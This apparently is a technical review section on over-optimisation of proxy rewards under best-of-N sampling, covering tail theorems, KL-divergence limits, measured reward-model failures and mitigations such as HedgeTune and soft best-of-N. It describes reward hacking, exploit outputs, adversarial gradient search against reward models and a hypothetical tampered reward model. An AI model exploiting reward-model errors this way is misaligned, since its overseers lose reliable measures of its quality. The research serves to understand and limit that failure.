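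### Heavy and light tails

Most theorems about other kinds of error are about a simpler rule than best-of-N. This rule returns a random output from those that score above a threshold. Once we know the runner-up's score among N draws, the winner is a random output from all the generator's outputs that score higher, so best-of-N is a threshold rule in which the runner-up's score is the threshold. On average, a share 2/(N + 1) of the generator's outputs score above the runner-up, which is 0.2% for N = 1,000. As N grows, the runner-up's score passes any fixed score that the generator can exceed, so best-of-N approaches the same limit as the simpler rule does when its threshold rises.

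The effect of a high threshold depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose that 20% of a generator's answers are correct (V = 1), the rest are wrong (V = 0), and the error is independent of V. The table shows the share of answers above each threshold that are correct, for three kinds of error. The normal error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exponential error exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1.

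| Proxy score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 81% | 40% | 46% |
| 5 | 97% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40% | 20.5% |

To score above 10, a correct answer needs an error above 9 and a wrong answer needs one above 10. Normal errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as normal errors above 10, so almost every answer that passes is correct. For exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at any threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't change the share of correct answers. For power-law errors, the ratio falls from 1.37 at a threshold of 10 to 1.03 at a threshold of 100. At the higher threshold, being correct barely helps an answer pass, and the share of correct answers returns to 20%.

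Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the normal and power-law results. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem for heavy tails assumes that

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error;
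- large values of V are much rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

Then, as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it returns to the average over all outputs, so the optimisation produces no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

In the theorem for light tails, V and X are again independent, and V has a finite average but no upper limit. The error's tail must thin out so fast that the probability of exceeding x + 1, divided by the probability of exceeding x, tends to zero as x grows. Normal errors meet this condition and exponential errors do not. The average true reward above the threshold then grows without limit. In the table, V can't exceed 1, so the average approaches 1 instead.

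Both proofs rest on the comparison made in the table. A threshold c multiplies the weight of outputs with true reward v by the probability that the error exceeds c − v. With heavy-tailed error, this probability hardly depends on v once c is large, so the distribution of V keeps its original shape. The rest of the proof shows that exceptions are too rare to matter. Outputs that pass because V is enormous are far rarer than those that pass because the error is enormous, and outputs that combine a fairly large V with a fairly large error are rarer still. With light-tailed error, the probability rises steeply with v, so a high enough threshold makes outputs above any chosen level of V outweigh those below it.

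The exponential case is the boundary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, solve it for a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, and also find that the average true reward rises at first and then stays exactly constant. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless, and a strong one when further optimisation lowers the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression from useless to harmful optimisation as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

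A high correlation between proxy and true scores over ordinary outputs gives little protection if the error has a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that safely selecting the top 1% when the error may have such a tail requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N, with N up to 65,536 and 100 trials for each setting. In most settings they gave V twice the standard deviation of X, so true reward explained most of the variation in ordinary scores. With normal error, the true reward of the highest-scoring sample rose steadily with N. They then combined three heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of V. In five of the six combinations, true reward rose and then started to fall at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the tested range. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, true reward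 never rose noticeably.

Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore cause over-optimisation under best-of-N. But it can't push the average true reward below the generator's average without selection, because an output with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the same proxy threshold. If the average does fall below that level, the error must depend on the true reward.

### Why a small KL divergence does not protect

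Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping the optimised distribution close to the generator's own is not enough to prevent bad errors if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any target average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence from the generator, however small, some distribution reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose a generator's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. Its average score is 1.5, and a score above a million has a probability of 10^−18. Raising this probability to one in 100,000, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same, increases the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. For normally distributed scores, the same divergence allows a gain of at most 0.024 standard deviations. Heavy tails allow larger gains because extreme scores grow faster than the KL divergence needed to make them a little less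 rare.

If V is light-tailed, the average true reward hardly changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 still follow the generator's ordinary distribution. A small sample of outputs will also look normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same results, originally said that the problem could be impossible to notice from the outputs. A commenter objected that such extreme rewards would be easy to catch as outliers during training, and the wording was changed from "impossible" to "difficult". The objection is even stronger for best-of-N, because a program computes every score and can flag an extreme one.

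Best-of-N also can't produce the distribution in this example at any practical N, because it can't make any output more than N times as likely, and this distribution makes scores above a million more likely by a factor of 10^13. The blog post recommends limiting the density ratio in this way as a remedy that still works when errors are heavy-tailed.

The reward-tilted distribution has no such limit. With heavy-tailed scores, the average of exp(λU) is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist. With independent errors whose tails are lighter than exponential, the weight exp(λU) splits into exp(λV) times exp(λX), so V has the same distribution as if we tilted by the true reward alone. If V has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as λ increases, which Kwa and colleagues prove for a weakening KL penalty.

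Kwa and colleagues also tried to produce catastrophic Goodhart in an experiment that retrained the generator. Their proxy was the score from one reward model, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to target a small fixed divergence. The proxy reward still passed a billion as the model's answers filled with "the". Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

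A bounded proxy reward has no heavy tail, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the average score. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing that order does not help. With the power-law error in the table, the share of correct answers would still fall back to 20%.

Clipping works differently because it creates ties. If we clip the scores in the table at 2 and break ties at random, the share of correct answers approaches 67% as N grows. If we clip at 10, it falls to 26%, and we can't tell from the proxy where to set the limit. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can distort a reward whose extreme values are real. For example, an automated stock trader would get no extra reward for huge gains and no extra penalty for huge losses.

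### The tails of actual reward models

To find out whether reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion, both of which performed reasonably well on a standard benchmark. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They then had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and scored those with Starling.

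Kwa and colleagues compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail declines. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text were also close to normal, and the Hill estimator gave no sign of a heavy tail. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the scores on Llama's text because a language model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

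They conclude that the scores are probably light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. This doesn't strictly follow, since a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel each other, but that would be an odd coincidence. According to the blog post, heavy tails are more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of reward.

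A sample of this size also can't rule out rare faults. If one output in 16,000 had an absurdly high score, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such output 37% of the time, yet best-of-1,000 would return one for about 6% of prompts.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

If the light-tailed errors were also independent of the true reward, the true reward should keep rising under best-of-N, yet Gao and colleagues measured a rise followed by a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, because outputs with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that better searches might find heavy tails in the open models. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, which is one form of dependence.

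Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. Requiring the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward is not enough, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, the true reward V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middle range, where the proxy is noisy. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true reward as 0, but it is actually 1, because within the noisy range a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, the true reward no longer grows indefinitely as the proxy score rises.

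A small change to this example produces over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy is noisy only for poor outputs, those with V between −2 and −1, and exact for all others. Among outputs with a proxy score above 1, the average true reward is about 1.3. Above 3 it is about 0.5, and above 5 it is about −1.3, well below the generator's own average of 0. This happens because the proxy is less reliable for bad outputs than for good ones, and it requires no heavy tail or systematic bias. Such a difference in reliability seems plausible for a reward model whose training data contained few outputs that were bad in unusual ways.

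Nor does over-optimisation need unlimited scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correlates at 0.88 with the true reward over the generator's ordinary outputs. The average true reward rises from 0.74 without optimisation to 0.84 at best-of-4, where the proxy mostly helps to avoid mediocre answers. It is slightly below 0.74 by best-of-19 and falls to 0.54 at best-of-64, because the 64 draws usually include the exploit, which is selected whenever it appears.

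Majka and El-Mhamdi study a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward, V, is small. In their model V is never negative and averages 1, but the average V of outputs above the proxy threshold falls to zero as the threshold rises. With one choice of their constants, outputs with an error above 10 have an average V of 0.01. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A lighter tail makes large errors rarer at every level of V, so a large error requires an even smaller V.

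El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which optimising the proxy drives the average true reward to minus infinity, although the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. The tail of the error is thickest where the true reward is worst, so the highest scores come from the worst outputs. Predicting this failure requires knowing how the largest errors relate to quality, not just the average size of the error, and that relationship is seldom clear from a sample of ordinary outputs.

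### Inputs that only a gradient search reaches

Tail theorems describe selection from a generator's own outputs, but a gradient search can leave that distribution. Sören Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, compares such a search to making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong result. Best-of-N sampling relies on having enough random errors to choose from, whereas a gradient search relies on the many directions in which it can change an input.

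Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Starling. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, uses the derivative of the reward to pick candidate replacement tokens, then tests them. After 1,000 rounds on a sequence of 133 tokens, the best result had a reward of only 2.24. Its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was about −1,340, so Llama would produce it about once in 10^582 attempts, far too rarely for best-of-N to ever find it.

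To see whether such a sequence could cause catastrophic Goodhart, they considered a generator that returns it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The KL divergence is approximately

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

and, taking Llama's average reward as −0.33, the gain in average reward is

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

The paper prints these two results correctly, but its formulas have sign errors and would give −13.44 and 0.019. The gain is tiny for such a large divergence. Best-of-N reaches 13.35 nats at about 1.7 million draws, which would raise a normally distributed score by about five standard deviations.

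This is evidence against heavy tails in Starling, but it isn't strong, because it comes from one search method applied to one reward model. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out much higher scores elsewhere. The calculation also assumes a penalty on KL divergence. A plain gradient search has no such penalty and could return the sequence every time, for a reward gain of 2.57 at a divergence of about 1,340 nats.

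We also can't judge from the sampled scores whether a sequence of this kind is any good. The tail of the score distribution depends on both the reward model and the source of outputs, which is why Starling's scores looked normal on Llama's text and ambiguous on random tokens. Sixteen thousand samples from Llama cover roughly the range that best-of-N can reach with a few thousand draws, but they contain almost no information about inputs with a probability of 10^−582.

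A gradient search can exploit a proxy's error even when that error is exactly normally distributed and independent. The proxy in the earlier faint-texture example has such an error and would pass every test of sampled tails, but plain gradient ascent on the finished output still gets almost all of its gain from the texture.

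## What happens to true quality as N grows

The true reward might start to fall after ten draws, after ten thousand, or at no N that anyone would use. This depends on the errors of the particular reward model, so researchers have to find it by experiment rather than derive it from theory. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model for this. Most later experiments use questions with checkable answers, so the gold reward is whether the selected answer is correct.

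### A law for the gold score

The generator in the main experiment was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Gao and colleagues first trained it on answers written by people, then kept its weights fixed for best-of-N. It responded to a wide range of written instructions, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model compared 100,000 pairs of its answers. The researchers trained their proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the other 10,000 for testing. They then selected answers with each proxy at many values of N and recorded the winners' average gold score, scaled so that the gold score had a standard deviation of 1.

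Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For every proxy, the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d (α − β d)

where α and β are positive constants that differ from proxy to proxy. α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β sets how fast that gain wears off. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / (2β)

Substituting this value into the formula gives a maximum gold score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and four times the KL divergence.

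Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only as points on a graph, so the conversion to N below uses illustrative values. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is one standard deviation above the unoptimised average. The KL divergence at the peak is 4 nats, and solving log N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 147. The next table repeats the calculation for other peak positions.

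| Peak at d | KL divergence (nats) | N at the peak | N at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 147 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 24 million |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 200 billion |

N grows roughly as exp(d²), so a small shift in the peak's d changes the best N greatly. The curve is very flat near its top. If the peak is at 147 draws, 6 draws give three quarters of the maximum gain, and 1,470 draws lose only about 6% of it. Under this law, overshooting the best N tenfold mostly wastes computation.

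Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying several on data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with N = 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier data still matched. This was an advance prediction, but only of the shape of the gold curve under best-of-N. They had no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose slightly less than linearly in d, and no data beyond 10 nats, where the formula implies losses without limit.

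The researchers interpret the two constants as two kinds of failure. In their view, noise in the proxy makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, as normally distributed error would, and β reflects extremal failure. The first author posted the results online under the username leogao, and a commenter doubted that the two effects could separate so neatly. The reply was that they do for simple noise, but that the rest was "a bit blurry". The formula fits the measurements well whether or not this interpretation is right.

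### Better reward models, more data and larger generators

With the same generator and the same 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically with the size of the reward model. β fell as size increased, and larger reward models reached higher gold scores. Because the trends are smooth, Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from a reward model's size.

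With a 12-million-parameter reward model, training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, though the constants varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

The researchers also suspected that reward models that predict unseen comparisons equally well would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this at N = 1,000. It suggests that accuracy on such comparisons gives some indication of over-optimisation, at least among reward models of one family trained on one gold model's labels.

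Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same N. The larger generator gained less from selection because it started from better answers, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for both. The pattern was the same when they repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, but two generator sizes are too few to establish a trend.

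### Reinforcement learning against the same reward models

Gao and colleagues also optimised against their proxies with proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning that changes the generator's weights. The gold score followed a different law:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are new constants, and the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The researchers tried formulas without this defect, but those predicted the later part of the curve less well.

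Reinforcement learning led to a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N because each training step starts from the previous step's generator, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The two methods look much more alike when we plot the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score. It later overtook best-of-N and peaked at a higher gold score in this experiment, although by then retraining had moved the generator much further.

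Adding a KL divergence penalty during training did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It raised the proxy score, widening the gap between the two. The gold score stopped changing earlier, much as if training had ended sooner. Gao and colleagues trust this result less than their others because they saw signs that it depends on the training settings.

### Correct answers as the gold reward

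A proxy reward model may share the gold model's mistakes. All the reward models in these experiments came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make their results differ from those with human judges. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident answers, for instance, the gold score would not show a decline in quality caused by overconfidence. The experiment also leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend, which leogao says plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

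Mathematics problems avoid much of this trouble because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. A year before the gold-model experiments, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already seen best-of-N get worse on such problems. They wrote a collection of 8,500 school-level word problems called GSM8K and trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The training had three steps:

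1. Train a generator for two passes over the training problems.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train the verifier for one pass over these labelled solutions.

The generator then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and Cobbe and colleagues selected the one the verifier scored highest. With a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem, or about 5 nats, and then started to fall. They give the size of the fall only in a graph. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

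Cobbe and colleagues infer that their verifier may often have used coarse heuristics to tell solutions apart. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verifiers were effective even when much smaller than their generators. The labels were also imperfect, because solutions that reached the correct number through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

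The type of reward model also affects when accuracy starts to fall. *Sample, Don't Search* tested best-of-N with a reward model trained on mathematics problems and with general ones trained on the Tülu 3 preference dataset, which covers many kinds of task. Accuracy eventually fell with both types, but it started falling at a smaller computing budget with the general reward models.

### Measurements with recent reward models

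With recent reward models, true quality often does not fall within the tested range of N. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then scored the answers. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported fall in true quality by N = 256.

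This is consistent with the law that Gao and colleagues found, which predicts only a tiny fall over such a range. With the Tülu 3 reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 was highest at N = 64 and 0.5 percentage points lower at N = 256, well within the sampling error. Under the law, accuracy that peaked at N = 64 would lose about 4% of its gain by N = 256. If selection had raised accuracy by 10 points, the drop would be 0.4 points, too small to detect with 500 problems.

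The same reward model did fail clearly when Gui, Shao and colleagues gave it the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). Two further tests showed that lacking the right question was not enough to explain this fall. In one, the researchers kept the usual conversation format but replaced the question with a note that they had omitted it. In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points in the first test and 1.0 in the second, and neither fall was distinguishable from zero.

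The first test without questions had also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, which may have caused much of the failure. Even in this format, the answers selected by a Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters kept improving up to N = 256. The failure therefore depended on how the reward model handled an unfamiliar input, as one would expect of extremal failure.

Results were worse on code than on mathematics. Gui, Shao and colleagues also analysed a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four generators, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on five kinds of task. They used 13 reward models, and in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than an average answer. All six came from MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The table shows the four combinations with the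 clearest losses.

| Reward model | N with the highest accuracy | Accuracy lost by N = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus produced the familiar rise and fall in true quality as N grew. With the other three reward models, best-of-N at every N above 1 did worse than a single random answer. One of these, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can also fail this way. The results also varied with the generator, and the researchers did not determine which features of the programs caused the scoring errors.

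In these data, the reward models that failed at the top of their range also ranked ordinary answers poorly. Given one case in which a smaller N would help and one in which it would not, the average correctness of the top four answers identifies the first case 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, identifies it 97% of the time. The spread of the highest scores, which uses no information about correctness, does so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Starling model showed no heavy tail on ordinary text, because wrong answers can get the highest scores even without a heavy tail.

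### Averages that hide falls on individual problems

Best-of-N can get much worse on some problems even as the average rises. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six recent reward models and simulated best-of-N up to N = 8,192, or about 8 nats. The table gives the percentage of correct selections for four of the reward models, first over all cases and then over those the researchers counted as reward hacking.

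| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacking, N = 32 | Hacking, N = 512 | Hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 17.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| RM-RB2 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 |

Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws with all four reward models. On the hacking cases, accuracy changed little up to a few hundred draws and then collapsed, though it fell less with the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model.

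There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the collapse. First, these cases were grouped together because they got worse, so a fall was guaranteed, and the columns do not show how common the problem is. Second, the pool of stored answers is barely larger than the largest N. A simulated draw of 8,192 from 10,000 contains the pool's top-scoring answer at least 56% of the time, so the result for a single problem depends heavily on whether that one answer is correct. The averages over all cases are much less sensitive to this.

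Yano and colleagues explain the different curves by treating best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. The beginning of the curve depends on ordinary comparisons. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and a the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 is correct if both draws are correct, or if one is correct and wins, which has total probability

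p² + 2p(1 − p)a

This exceeds p by p(1 − p)(2a − 1), so the second draw helps whenever a is above one half. With p = 0.4 and a = 0.7, accuracy rises from 40% to 49.6%.

For large N, the upper tails decide the contest. If the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger spread. This is the same kind of failure as in the earlier example of a proxy that was noisy only for poor outputs. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up at about

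N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

The formula shows why true quality can fall at such different values of N. A difference in means of 2 and a difference in standard deviations of 1 give N ≈ 7. Halving the difference in standard deviations raises N to about 3,000.

In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but wrong answers had a larger spread. If the scores followed bell curves, accuracy would eventually fall in all of these cases, often early. For example, the smallest Skywork model gave Llama 3 8B's correct answers to MATH problems an average score of 6.1 with a standard deviation of 1.9, while wrong answers averaged 3.4 with a standard deviation of 2.8. The formula puts the crossover at about 70 draws, but average accuracy over all problems with this reward model was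 still rising at 8,192 draws.

The shape of the distributions probably explains part of the difference. Both groups of scores had longer tails below the average than above it, so some of the extra spread among wrong answers came from very low scores, which best-of-N never selects. Pooled averages also hide large differences between problems. A larger spread among wrong answers is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't enough to predict that accuracy will fall at any practical N.

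A small, consistent bias towards wrong answers can also do more harm as N grows. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and correct and wrong answers both have standard normal scores, but someone tampers with the reward model so that every wrong answer gets a bonus of 0.1. A correct answer then beats a wrong one 47% of the time, and accuracy is 48.6% at N = 2 but about 42% at N = 1,000. Even at N = 1,000, the tampering lowers the winners' average score under the original reward model by less than 0.01, so someone who checked the selections with that model would hardly notice a change.

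### How far a measured curve can reassure

A higher correlation between proxy and true reward can delay the fall in true quality without preventing it. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated a proxy with very heavy-tailed error and raised its correlation with the true reward from 0.5 to 0.95. The peak moved only from N = 12 to N = 32, and the loss by N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward. With less heavy-tailed error and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the loss was only 0.02. With normal error, no fall occurred at any correlation.

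The range of N tested therefore matters as much as the quality of the reward model. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in how they rank the top fraction δ of a generator's outputs, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can thus change accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points at N = 32, which a small test could easily miss, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000.

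## Ways to limit over-optimisation under best-of-N

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to sample fewer outputs. Other methods keep N large but do not always select the highest-scoring output, or they correct the scores before selecting. The right settings for all of these methods depend on the errors in the proxy reward, which cannot be identified from its scores alone.

### Choosing N

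*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. The highest bidder is often someone who overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring of N draws is often one that the proxy overrated. The curse alone doesn't make the true reward fall, since selection still helps when the errors are independent and normally distributed. The true reward falls only if it declines among the top-scoring draws.

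Let u be the percentile of an output's proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at that percentile. Best-of-N returns percentile u with density N u^(N−1), so its average true reward depends only on N and g. According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, as N grows, this average either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

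The first version of the paper states the theorem too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. If g(u) = 36u − 64u² + 33u³, the average true reward turns twice: it rises from 4.92 at N = 1 to 5.20 at N = 2, falls to 4.77 at N = 12, and then climbs back towards 5. The average is certain to turn at most once if g does. Slightly increasing N changes the average by a weighted sum of the slopes of g, and a larger N shifts the weight towards the top percentiles. So if g rises up to some percentile and falls beyond it, the change can switch from gain to loss only once.

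HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds the peak from a sample of outputs with both proxy and gold scores.

1. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. For a trial value of N, average the gold score times (1/N + ln u), weighting each output by N u^(N−1). The result is the slope of the average gold reward at that N.
3. Adjust N until the slope is zero, then round it to a whole number.

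Suppose that g(u) = u − u^50/2. The true reward then stays close to the percentile u up to about 0.9 and drops to 0.5 at u = 1. The average true reward is N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 50)), which peaks at N = 11.25. Best-of-11 averages 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a single draw and 0.52 for best-of-1,000.

HedgeTune needs gold scores only for this one calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But the sample must contain enough high-scoring outputs. Best-of-100 returns an output from the top 1% of the generator's distribution 63% of the time, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs contains only about ten from that top 1%. A single N also doesn't suit every prompt. Yano and colleagues found problems on which accuracy collapsed as N grew, while the average over all problems was still rising.

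Khalaf and colleagues used HedgeTune to find the peak in an artificial test where they had made the proxy wrong about the top-scoring answers. For a more realistic test with trained proxies, they used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model's answers to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, and in some runs they corrupted 25% of the labels. Where the gold score rose and then fell, they found the best N by an ordinary search over possible settings. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, it was best not to select at all.

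### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and returns draw i with probability

exp(λ r_i) / (exp(λ r_1) + … + exp(λ r_N))

where r_i is its proxy reward. At λ = 0 this is an ordinary sample from the generator. With two draws that score 1 and 0, a λ of 2 returns the better one 88% of the time.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the generator is at most

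log(N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−λR)))

For R = 1 and λ = 2, this limit is 1.5 nats at N = 10 and just under 2 nats at N = 1,000, and it never exceeds 2. So with λ fixed, drawing more samples can't keep moving the output further from the generator. For very large λ, the limit becomes log N, which is about one nat above the exact value for best-of-N.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, meaning the gap in average true reward between soft best-of-N and a method that always returns the generator's best possible output. Their bound is a sum of three terms:

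- the size of the proxy's error, multiplied by a coverage factor that is larger when the generator rarely produces the outputs with the highest true or proxy reward;
- a sampling term that shrinks to zero as N grows;
- log(C)/λ, where C is 1 divided by the generator's probability of producing a truly best output.

λ affects how the error in the first term is averaged. When λ is small, the term uses roughly the mean squared error, and when λ is large, the single worst error dominates. Ordinary best-of-N therefore pays the full price of the worst error but has no third term. Softening lowers the bound if the proxy has rare, large errors, and raises it if the proxy is accurate.

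This comparison is between upper bounds, so it does not prove that soft best-of-N has lower regret. The bounds are also loose. If the generator produces a top output 1% of the time, whether judged by the true or the proxy reward, the coverage factor is 20. An error of 0.05 then allows a regret of 1, which is the whole range of rewards when R = 1.

Aminian and colleagues had OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, answer prompts from a dataset of safety attacks, and used another language model to judge the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and softening reduced the fall. Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit in their artificial test, which used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They built over-optimisation into the test by reversing the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring answers. Even when the reversal affected only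 the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 draws. Finding the best λ again required gold scores.

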